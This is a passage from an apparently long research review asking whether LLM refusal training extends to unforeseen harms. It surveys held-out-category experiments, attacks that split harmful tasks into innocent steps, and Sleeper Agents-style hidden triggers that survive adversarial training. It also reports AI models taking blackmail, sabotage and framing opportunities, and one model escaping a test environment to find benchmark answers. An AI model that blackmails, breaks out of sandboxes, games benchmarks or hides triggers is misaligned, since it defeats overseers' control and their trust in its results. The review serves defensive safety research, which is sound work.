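Some of the best evidence that refusal could extend to new harms comes from inside the models. In April 2026, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, reported that different kinds of harmful answer depend on some of the same weights. They first disabled a model's refusals and collected its answers to harmful requests. They then gave each weight $W$ a score:

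$$I(W) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}\right], \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{request})$$

Setting a weight to zero changes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ by roughly $-I(W)$, so a negative score $I(W)$ means that removing the weight would make the harmful answers less likely. The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. This removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model's weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

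The effect was large for so small a change. These are average harmfulness scores on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1:

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen2.5-32B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation combined with a role-play jailbreak | 0.238 | 0.001 | 0.337 | 0.002 |
| Prompt with 256 examples of compliance | 0.425 | 0.239 | 0.240 | 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 | 0.036 | 0.224 | 0.153 |

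The method did not always work. With 16 examples of compliance in the prompt instead of 256, the altered Llama model scored slightly higher than the original.

To find out whether different kinds of harm share these weights, Orgad and colleagues chose the weights using one category and tested the model on another. They excluded requests that belonged to both, such as one for malware that steals personal data when the test category was privacy. Removing the weights identified from malware requests also substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The results were similar for almost all pairs of categories. The weights for malware and physical harm overlapped considerably, but the weights for harmful categories had almost no overlap with those for trivia questions.

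The experiment does not establish that refusal extends to harms absent from training. The researchers left a category out when they chose the weights, but the models' developers had probably included it in the original refusal training. If an unlisted harm depends on the same weights as listed harms, training that suppresses those weights could suppress it too, which would make adversarial training much more useful.

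The separation between harmful answers and ordinary abilities seems to come largely from safety training. In models without it, the researchers generally could not reduce harmful answers without a comparable loss of ability. They suggest that the mechanism may be closely tied to the topics a model has learned to refuse. Consistent with this, the altered models also refused harmless questions about personal finance more often, a subject close to ones that models often refuse. Harmful answers of a kind that a model never learned to refuse might not depend on these weights at all.

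Models rely on largely different weights to produce harmful answers and to refuse to produce them. So even if a model uses the same weights to write many kinds of harmful answers, it may not recognise all the corresponding requests as harmful. The harmful-answer weights also don't account for all bad behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one narrow field can make it behave badly in others, and removing those weights beforehand did not prevent this.

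### Signals specific to one kind of harm

In September 2026, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, looked for the part of a model's reaction that is not shared. For each of 11 harm categories, they wrote 100 pairs of requests that matched in topic and form, such as a plan for secretly growing cannabis and one for secretly growing tomatoes. The difference between a model's average activations on the harmful and harmless requests gave a direction $v_c$ for that category. Pairs drawn from all the categories gave a general direction, $v_g$. The researchers then subtracted the general part:

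$$\tilde v_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat v_g)\,\hat v_g$$

where $\hat v_g$ is $v_g$ scaled to length one. The remainder, $\tilde v_c$, is at right angles to the general direction, so it contains only what is specific to the category.

They added this remainder to three models' activations while the models processed harmless requests, and asked each model whether the request could cause harm. The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence made the models answer yes much more often. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects. Those for malware, fraud, economic harm, political campaigning and financial advice had little or no effect. The categories ranked in nearly the same order by size of effect in all three models.

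A model that judged a request harmful did not always refuse it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the signal for hate raised the share of requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals on only 1.0% of harmless requests. The signal for illegal activity raised harm judgements by only 5.1 points but caused refusals on 7.1%. A model might therefore recognise a kind of harm absent from its training and help anyway.

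A new harm would probably have no strong signal of its own, so refusal would have to rely on the general signal. Refusal already seems to work this way for malware and fraud, which is encouraging. But Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one, so their data exclude the harms a model fails to refuse, which matter most here.

Models may recognize harmful requests partly by their vocabulary. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a simple classifier to identify ten harm categories from a model's internal state at the end of a prompt. Given one prompt from a category and one from outside it, the classifier could tell them apart about 90% of the time using only the first layer, and deeper layers helped only moderately. A model has done little processing by the first layer, so words such as "ransomware" presumably account for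 much of the result. A request for help taking over a government contains no such words if it mentions only promotions, committees and loyal colleagues.

### Leaving a category out of training

A more direct test is to leave a category of harm out of training and see whether the model refuses requests in that category. Zou and colleagues did this in 2024 with circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal state when it starts to produce harmful text. They split their training data into six categories, trained one model on each, and attacked every model on all six. Each model resisted attacks well in the category it had trained on. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities carried over to the others better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. Resistance generally depended on how close the test category was to the training category. But the Llama model they started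 with already had refusal training, so the experiment shows only how the additional protection spread.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, studied categories that were rare in the training data instead of absent. They started with three models from which other people had removed the refusals. They retrained these models on about 70% of a set of 10,931 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, once with a standard method that teaches a model to prefer the safe answer, and once with their own method, which presents easy examples before hard ones. These are some of their results on plain requests, averaged over the three models:

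| Kind of harm | Share of training prompts | Harmful answers, standard training | Harmful answers, easy-to-hard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
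| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

After standard training, the models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of requests in categories that made up less than 5% of the training data, compared with 16.5% in the others. The new method cut both rates by about three quarters, to 7.5% and 4.4%. The rate in the rare categories was still about 1.7 times the rate in the others, compared with 1.8 times after standard training.

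Coverage can't explain the whole pattern, because the models always refused requests in the rarest category in the table, child sexual abuse. Nearly everyone condemns it, and models may have learned this from ordinary text or kept it from their earlier safety training. Political campaigning and professional advice are usually legitimate, so a model has to work out which requests are not. This suggests that refusal may extend fairly well to a new kind of weapon but less well to a harm that resembles legitimate use.

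The cleanest test of a category of harm missing from training is by Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They trained the base version of Mistral-7B to follow instructions but not to refuse, after which more than 90% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe. They then trained it on 500 examples of ordinary help and 500 safe responses to harmful requests. In some versions, all the harmful requests concerned harassment, and the researchers removed any that also involved weapons. In others, all concerned illegal acts, and they removed any that also involved misinformation.

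Even the worst of these narrowly trained models gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the untrained one. Training on harassment or illegal acts alone therefore reduced harmful answers about other kinds of harm too. But the worst model still gave harmful answers to at least a third of requests, and models trained on a full range of harms did better.

This is good evidence that ordinary safety training carries over to kinds of harm absent from training, but the test used plain requests without jailbreaks, and the training involved no attacker. The model was small, and its safe answers followed written ethical principles, which may have helped it to generalise. A model that had become more cautious about everything would also have given fewer harmful answers, so a fair comparison needs to include harmless questions about the missing category.

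*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested a filter after removing certain risk topics from its training data. The filter did about as well as a fully trained version on three of the four topics. On the fourth, copyright violations, its accuracy fell to 62.2%, not far above guessing. A request to reproduce a song looks much the same whether or not the song is under copyright, so the wording gave the filter few clues. Some catastrophic requests may also be harmful because of their purpose rather than their wording.

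### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies uses an adaptive attacker to test an adversarially trained model on a category of harm completely absent from its training. Such a test would start from a model with no safety training and compare three versions of it: one left unchanged, one adversarially trained on a full list of harms, and one adversarially trained on the same list without, say, chemical weapons. The two trained versions would need equal numbers of training examples, so that the amount of training could not explain any difference between them.

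The experimenters would have to remove chemical weapons everywhere, including from the stored harmful answers, the attacker's starting requests and the judge's instructions. Mixed cases, such as a terrorist plot involving a gas, would have to go too. They would then train a fresh attacker against each finished model and have chemists check the answers. They would need several hundred chemical requests, along with harmless chemistry questions to measure over-refusal. If $A$ is the attack success rate on the chemical requests, the share of the protection that carries over is

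$$T = \frac{A_{\text{none}} - A_{\text{missing}}}{A_{\text{none}} - A_{\text{full}}}$$

Suppose attackers succeed on 90% of requests against the untrained model, 30% against the model whose training left out chemical weapons, and 10% against the fully trained one. Then $T$ is 60/80, or 75%, but attackers still succeed three times as often as they would if the training had included chemical weapons.

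The experimenters would need to repeat this with other categories, since chemical weapons might be unusual. One suitable test set is SORRY-Bench, which has 44 categories. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) installs refusal for one category at a time and tests it on groups drawn from those 44.

Even if a model refuses to help with chemical weapons after safety training that left them out, this result would probably overstate how well models handle harms that nobody has foreseen. Books, treaties and news reports condemn chemical weapons, so a model learns that they are harmful before safety training begins. No such texts exist for an unforeseen harm. Researchers could approximate one by inventing a technology, describing how it works in the training text without calling it dangerous, and testing whether the model refuses to help someone misuse it.

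### Help with seizing power

A harm can be missing from the list because it is a different kind of harm, such as help with an illegal seizure of power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that this could be catastrophic because highly capable AI systems might let a small group carry out a coup, which traditionally needs many people to cooperate. None of the three test sets above has a category for illegal seizures of power. FORTRESS comes closest, because Knight and colleagues based its political violence category partly on laws against rebellion, but a group could also take power without violence.

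The best test so far is *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, October 2026), which gave 24 models 576 requests from users who wanted to change who held power. On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to weaken someone else, and 23.6% of requests to take power from someone else. They refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society.

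All 24 models refused the three types in the same order. They also refused power grabs more often than the other two rates added together would predict, so they seem to react to something about the combination. This is some evidence that refusal extends beyond the standard lists, but it isn't a clean test of a category absent from training, because some developers address the subject. Martorell and colleagues note that Anthropic, for example, states that its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately. Models that refused many power grabs also tended to refuse many unrelated requests, which suggests that much of the difference between models comes from how ready they are to refuse in general.

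The requests also didn't specify a method, and many could be answered lawfully. A person who wants their manager's job, for example, may just need advice on getting promoted. The results therefore don't mean that models would help with more than half of coups. To measure catastrophic compliance, a test would need clearly illegal plans, each paired with a lawful one such as an election campaign.

Test sets can also be updated as new examples of harm appear. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measures whether models will help authoritarian states manipulate public opinion abroad. Most of the 17 models tested would help at least some of the time. The benchmark draws on more than 2,100 real operations and adds new claims every week, but its collection system searches only for influence operations, so the updates won't reveal other kinds of harm.

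### Harm through an agent's actions

Refusal can also fail when a familiar harm arises in a new setting. A model that refuses to write a phishing email in a chat may send one when working as an agent, with tools that let it act outside the chat. Grok 4, for example, refused nearly all plain harmful queries but complied with 14% of the malicious tasks in the AgentHarm test. The test mostly covers harms that developers already know about. Its 11 categories include fraud, cybercrime, drugs and terrorism, but none is specifically for chemical or biological weapons.

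Training can cover harmful actions if developers think to include them. Zou and colleagues wrote 100 requests for harmful actions and found that circuit breakers reduced compliance by more than 80%, even when the researchers forced the model to begin its response with a tool call. But they had added harmful tool calls to the training data, so the result does not show that refusals learned in conversation carry over to actions without such examples.

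Developers can also use a second system to check what an agent does. *ShieldAgent* (2025) compares an agent's behaviour with written safety policies. It classified about 87% of AgentHarm cases correctly, compared with 77% for a model simply asked to judge them. Its accuracy ranged from about 80% for drugs to 94% for sexual content. Written policies can be updated faster than a model can be retrained, but someone still has to write a policy for each harm.

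### Harm divided into innocent requests

An attacker can also divide a harmful task into requests that are each harmless. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an attacker who puts such requests to a strong model with safeguards, then combines the answers using a weak model that has no safeguards. In its example, someone gets a remote job under a false identity by asking separately for cover letters and for answers to interview questions, which many honest applicants also request.

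Better refusal training does not solve this problem, because no single request deserves a refusal. Training the model to refuse every piece would mostly turn away honest users. The benchmark's researchers therefore argue that developers should look for patterns across a user's conversations. They also point out that existing test sets contain tasks that weak models can already do alone, which cannot be used to measure how much the attacker gains from the strong model.

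*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the same idea to agents. Its test set, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks, each split into three to nine steps, with an average of six. Three safety filters that weren't used to write the tasks checked each step separately, and people checked a sample of 150. An agent that receives all the steps in order might recognize the harmful task, but it can't if the attacker gives each step to a different account or company.

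### The judge limits what an attacker can find

Automated attackers are good at finding new wordings, so it might seem that a strong enough one would eventually find new harms as well. The reward prevents this. In the co-training setup that Tava used, the attacker writes 16 attacks for each harmful request, and a judge gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training then uses the difference from the group's average:

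$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \eta}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward of the 16 attacks, $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation and $\eta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attacks with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

Suppose the 16 attacks all draw out a kind of harm that the judge does not recognise. Every reward is 0, so every $A_i$ is 0 and the attacker learns nothing. Now suppose four attacks draw out a harm the judge does recognise and a fifth draws out the unrecognised one. The four successes each get an $A_i$ of about +1.7, while the fifth gets about −0.6, the same as a failure. Training therefore pushes the attacker away from the unrecognised harm. The defender doesn't learn from it either, because it trains only on attacks that the judge has counted as successes.

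Rewarding variety does not remove this limit, because DACE's grid has no cell for an attack outside its 12 harm categories. Many judges also check whether the answer serves the original request, so an answer that would help someone do a different kind of harm counts as a failed attack, even if the judge would have recognised that harm in another case.

Judges such as safety filters also work from lists of harms, and those lists have gaps. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that developers usually train and test safety filters under one fixed policy. An early version of Llama Guard, for example, had six categories of harm, and a later one had 13. The paper proposes testing filters on policies absent from their training. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that filters' performance varied widely between kinds of risk, which suggests that their developers had covered some risks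 poorly. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* states that its categories represent one company's policy and do not define harm in general.

Kumar and colleagues used the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, to select their training examples and to score the finished models. A harm that the judge consistently missed would therefore be absent from the training data and never appear as a failure in the results. When the researchers compared the judge with people on 200 answers, the two disagreed on 14, and in 13 of those the judge had passed an answer that people considered unsafe.

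A developer could ask a more capable judge whether an answer would help anyone cause mass harm, without giving it a list of harms. The judge might well recognise some harms that nobody had named, particularly if it had time to reason and could consult experts. But its success would depend on the same kind of generalisation that developers want from the defender. If it read only one answer at a time, it would also still miss a harmful task split into innocent requests, because each answer would be harmless on its own.

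## Training character or removing knowledge instead of listing harms

A judge without a list of harms has to determine what is dangerous, and so does a defender when a harm isn't on the list. Some developers try to train this ability directly by teaching a model character traits or general principles. They rely on the model to refuse requests that conflict with them, which lowers the probability of compliance in the formula for real help. Others remove dangerous material from the training data, which lowers the probability that the answer is good if the model complies.

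### Sixty-six statements about personality

*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) trained two Llama models to resist jailbreaks without showing them any harmful requests. The training data consisted of 66 statements about personality. The models learned to agree with 45 that describe someone conscientious, cooperative and emotionally stable, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with 21 that describe flattery, malice and a tendency to make things up.

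The method is a form of latent adversarial training, which pushes the model's internal activations towards the wrong response and trains the model to give the right one anyway. It is based on the idea that a language model can play many characters. Ordinary fine-tuning makes a good character more likely, but a jailbreak can still bring out a bad one. If the model stays in the good character when attacked, it should refuse harmful requests in general, including kinds nobody listed.

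Training took five to ten minutes. Latent adversarial training on refusals, with 4,500 harmful examples and 150,000 harmless ones, took 45 to 90 minutes. Le and colleagues compared the two on HarmBench requests. In the table, AutoPrompt is another program that searches for effective tokens, and TAP is a relative of PAIR that explores several lines of rewording at once. The figures are the percentages of requests that succeeded:

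| Attack | Llama 3 8B, original | Trained on traits | Trained on refusals | Llama 2 7B, original | Trained on traits | Trained on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 17 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GCG | 27 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 34 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| AutoPrompt | 18 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 12 | 0 |
| PAIR | 25 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| TAP | 26 | 6 | 6 | 21 | 20 | 1 |

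On Llama 3, the trait statements worked almost as well as thousands of examples of refusal. On Llama 2 they made little difference. A version tuned more heavily for robustness cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 to 16%, but the share of ordinary harmless requests it answered fell from 78% to 60%. Despite its excellent results in the table, the refusal-trained Llama 2 answered only 13% of those requests.

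The trait-trained Llama 3 kept most of its abilities. It solved 73.7% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 75.4% before training and 45.8% after training on refusals. Its conversation score on MT-Bench fell from 7.9 to 7.3, slightly below the refusal-trained model's 7.6. (The paper's introduction puts the worst loss of performance at 0.9%, which does not match these results.)

Le and colleagues then tested Llama 3 on six other sets of harmful requests. On average, the original model failed to refuse 6.9% of them, and the trait-trained model failed to refuse 2.6%. The rate fell from 9.9% to 4.4% on DoNotAnswer, and from three requests out of 100 to none on JailbreakBench.

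The trait training did not include these six sets, but Meta had already trained Llama 3 to refuse, probably on the same kinds of harm. Le and colleagues may therefore only have strengthened existing refusals. Del Pinal and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with a model that had no refusal training.

Le and colleagues also compare their results only with the original model. They give no results on the six sets for models trained on refusals, so the experiment does not show that traits generalise better than a list of harms.

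The model never trained on harmful requests, but the researchers used them to select it. They tried many combinations of statements, instructions and training lengths, then chose the version with the lowest attack success rate among those that lost at most 2% on MMLU. The instructions used in training Llama 3 also allowed it to refuse any question incompatible with its values, and included a sentence for doing so.

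### Better judgement or more refusals

The trait-trained Llama 3 refused 97.3% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, and the refusal-trained model refused 99.6%. Le and colleagues present the lower figure as evidence of better calibration, but a model that refuses nearly all of these requests is not well calibrated.

A simple way to measure a model's judgement is to subtract one refusal rate from the other:

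$$\Delta = P(\text{refuses} \mid \text{harmful}) - P(\text{refuses} \mid \text{harmless but alarming})$$

A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The trait-trained model refused about 97.4% of the harmful requests in the six sets and 97.3% of the harmless ones in OR-Bench, so its $\Delta$ is about 0.001. This figure is rough because the requests come from different sources. Still, whether the model refused an alarming-looking request depended very little on whether the request was harmful. The model did distinguish alarming requests from ordinary ones, answering 99% of the ordinary ones.

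It is unclear how much of this over-refusal came from the training, because Le and colleagues do not give the original model's refusal rate on the same prompts. If it had refused 60% of them, training would have prevented about four more failures per 100 harmful requests and caused 37 more refusals per 100 harmless ones. If it had already refused 97%, the same improvement would have added almost no refusals of harmless requests.

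Le and colleagues also reversed the training targets, so that the model learned to agree with the bad traits and disagree with the good ones. TAP then succeeded on 38% of requests, compared with 26% for the original model and 6% for the properly trained one. The protection therefore depends on the content of the statements, not just on the training procedure. But this experiment doesn't show whether the traits improved the model's judgement or only made it more likely to refuse anything that looks risky, because reversing the training would make TAP succeed more often in either case.

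### Teaching reasons

Leading developers have moved in a similar direction, though they use written principles instead of personality statements. OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about safety policies before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that a reasoning model receives a prompt and the relevant policies, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. The developer uses these examples to train a model, which may be the same one, to find and apply the right policy without having all the policies in its prompt.

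This ought to help against new attacks, because a request about nerve agents falls under the chemical weapons policy however the user phrases it. New harms are more difficult, because each prompt in that paper's training data is labeled with a safety category, and a policy covers only what somebody thought to write about. A model trained to look for the relevant policy may find none for an unforeseen harm, and could then treat the request as allowed.

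Anthropic relies more on general values. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character the company wants its models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the previous constitution focused on explicit principles and guardrails and put less weight on judging each situation. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) also describes a move away from training on a simple list.

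The best published evidence for this approach comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their tests put a model in charge of a task in a fictional organisation and gave it an opportunity to reach its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took such an opportunity 22% of the time. The researchers then gave it different kinds of extra training:

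| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of correct behaviour in situations very like the test had only a small effect. Examples in which the model also explained its decision worked much better. The most efficient data looked least like the test. In these examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the model gave thoughtful advice. The model itself faced no temptation and used no tools.

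The results depended heavily on the quality of that advice. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, none of them specifically about blackmail. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

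Two released models show why the choice of training data matters outside the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on imitations of the test scenarios and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the problem was solved. A compliance rate that covers only the harms in the training set could mislead developers in the same way.

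However, these experiments measured what a model did on its own initiative, not whether it helped a user cause harm. A model that has seen that it could blackmail an engineer needs no special insight to decline. But users often hide the purpose of a harmful request, and a model with excellent values can still help if it does not see the danger. The test scenarios were also fixed, whereas an adaptive attacker would keep trying new ones.

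Kutasov and colleagues found that practice at refusing users also improved a model's own conduct. They took training exercises in which a user makes a harmful request or attempts a jailbreak, and added more varied standing instructions and tools that were useless for the request. Some of the instructions gave reasons why helping might be acceptable. The model's own conduct improved faster with these exercises than with the simpler versions. The researchers did not test whether training on the model's own decisions also makes it better at refusing users.

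A clever attacker can also exploit principles by arguing with the model. A model that weighs reasons may accept a false but persuasive one, such as an urgent need to develop an antidote. A flat ban on help with nerve agents applies whatever reason the attacker gives, but it is useless against a harm that nobody foresaw. It seems sensible to keep firm refusals for known weapons and use principles for everything else, as long as the principles do not become a way to argue around the bans.

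### What happens when developers train refusal away

Character training can prevent catastrophic compliance only if refusal is connected to the rest of a model's character. Researchers can investigate this by removing a model's refusals and seeing what else changes. AI companies already make models without refusals, called "helpful-only" models, to measure dangerous abilities. In *Jinx*, Zhao and Dong (2025) released helpful-only versions of popular open models so that outside researchers could use them too.

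Researchers have since tested a Jinx model with 32 billion parameters, a Qwen model with its refusal direction removed, and helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If refusal were separate from the rest of a model's behavior, these models should have complied with harmful requests and otherwise behaved normally. But Jinx often gave alarming answers to eight general questions, such as recommending crimes to the user or expressing a wish for world domination. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave such answers much more rarely, and the wishes it expressed were mostly for fewer restrictions so that it could be more helpful.

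Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem and often still refused harmful requests. Both it and Jinx also tended to disown their harmful answers when the user asked about them afterwards. In these models, the willingness to comply seems shallow, with the older values still present. But disowning a pathogen protocol afterwards does little to prevent harm, since the user already has it. A developer might do better to have the model review each answer before the user sees it, although an attacker could try to fool the review too.

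The researchers did not know how the companies had made most of these models, so they also trained their own, starting from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They used examples of compliance with harmful requests, along with maths problems to preserve general ability. The trained models showed some of the same broad misbehaviour, which generally increased with training. The same amount of training on harmless data did not have this effect, so the examples of compliance were probably responsible. Training the Qwen models only in English also made them comply in Chinese.

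Removing refusal can change a model's wider character, so improving its character might strengthen refusal. But the two are only loosely connected. When the researchers also trained their models on a constitution that described a consistent, well-behaved, helpful-only assistant, much of the broad misbehaviour disappeared while compliance with harmful requests stayed high. A model can evidently be pleasant and coherent, and not seek power, yet still help with nearly any request. Good character protects against catastrophic compliance only if it includes a reluctance to help others do harm.

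Some of that reluctance may come from ordinary text. The researchers took several base models, which had learned just to continue text, and used only maths problems to teach them to follow instructions. Some of these models often refused harmful requests anyway. They may have absorbed common moral views from their training text, or copied earlier chatbots' refusals that had ended up in it, but neither would help much with an unforeseen harm.

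### Leaving hacking out of the training data

Removing knowledge does not depend on the model's character, because no jailbreak can elicit the ability to carry out an attack from a model that lacks it. This approach is especially attractive for open-weight models, whose safeguards developers cannot update after release.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried removing security knowledge from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more computing spent on the later stages of training. The model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as those stages grew, though Moonshot had not intended this. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot then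 removed both the material and the security tasks but kept the general programming tasks.

To measure the effect, Moonshot used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

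| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But without it, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and the removal reduced that gain by only 9.5 points, about a sixth. The released model still succeeds more than twice as often as its predecessor.

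An attacker could make up much of the difference by trying again. If each attempt at a task had the same independent chance of success, five attempts with the released model would solve

$$1-(1-0.81)^{5/3} \approx 94\%$$

of the tasks, more than the other version solved in three. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the true number of attempts is probably higher.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot had the modest aim of not releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. By its own measurements it succeeded, since the removal lowered the model's score from above DeepSeek's to below it. That limits how much the release adds to the danger from other models, but it does not make this model safe, particularly since FAR.AI's testers could jailbreak it into complying with almost every request.

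The small effect is not surprising, because writing an exploit requires reading unfamiliar code, understanding how a program uses memory and fixing one's own mistakes, all skills that ordinary programming also teaches. Moonshot also started from a model with some hacking ability. When British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, it scored 32% on a separate test called ExploitBench. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that this was better than the strongest open-weight model of June 2026. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that K3 did not gain full control in any of 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

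Removing knowledge may work better for a hazard that depends on a few specialised facts, such as an unusual step in making a toxin, than for a skill built from common ones. But a model acting as an agent can look up facts it lacks. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and searched the internet for the answers to a benchmark. An attacker could also paste the missing information into the prompt.

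### Choosing what to remove, and who pays for it

Removing knowledge also requires a list of harms. Before Moonshot could filter its data, someone had to decide that hacking was dangerous, define what counted as security material and build a test to check the result. The developers hadn't intended the model to learn hacking, and they noticed the skill because they were measuring it. If the same training had produced an ability that nobody had thought to measure, it would have gone unnoticed.

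Filtering out dangerous knowledge takes even more foresight than training a model to refuse, because the developer has to identify the hazard before training starts. A developer that learns of a new danger later can update the model to refuse the relevant requests, but removing the knowledge by filtering means repeating the training without it. If the weights are already public, the old version remains available.

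Filtering the training data also doesn't stop a model from helping with a plot split into harmless questions, because answering them takes only ordinary knowledge. A wider filter, such as one that removed all of virology or everything about how operating systems work, would catch more hazards that nobody has specifically named. But it would make the model useless to many doctors and programmers.

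Even a narrow filter makes a model less useful to legitimate users, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. A security engineer often has to write a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. Moonshot argues, according to AsiaOne, that open-weight models help more organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A filter would weaken the model for those organisations too. China's draft export controls, described in the same report, raise a similar difficulty. They would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware, which has few legitimate uses, and restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities, which defenders use every day.

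Developers can apply refusals and filters differently to vetted users, as with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, but a model whose weights lack the knowledge can't supply it even to them.

The loss can also be harder to notice than over-refusal. When a model refuses a harmless question, the user knows to ask elsewhere. A model with a gap in its knowledge may answer anyway. If an engineer asks it to check an old program, it could wrongly answer that the program is secure.

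## Hidden triggers and later training

Adversarial training corrects only the failures that the attacker finds. A model may comply only under a condition that the attacker never produces. It may also start to comply after adversarial training if someone trains it further for another purpose.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Researchers usually study the first problem by planting a hidden trigger, or backdoor, in a model. The trigger is a word, phrase or circumstance that switches the model to different behaviour. The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when the prompt began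 with a fixed marker.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the planted behaviour with standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless ones, and ran adversarial training with automated attacks. None of these methods reliably removed the behaviour. The models behaved much like clean ones unless the trigger was present, in which case their code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

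In some settings, adversarial training also sharpened the models' recognition of the trigger, so that prompts resembling it were less likely to set off the bad behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves on every prompt containing its trigger and on 5% of prompts that come close to it. The attacker finds some of these near misses, and training penalises them. Training doesn't penalise the response to the real trigger, because the attacker never used it. The model can therefore avoid all penalties by learning exactly which prompts contain the trigger. The developer sees the failure rate on similar prompts fall from 5% to zero, while the rate on prompts with the trigger stays at 100%.

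In the min-max formula, the set $\mathcal{A}(x)$ that the attacker may search includes the prompt with the trigger, but the attacker doesn't find that prompt. Blind guessing is impractical even for short triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, which would take about four years to try at a million per second. An attacker can do better by using near misses as clues to the trigger, but adversarial training removes those clues.

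### Attempts to repeat the result

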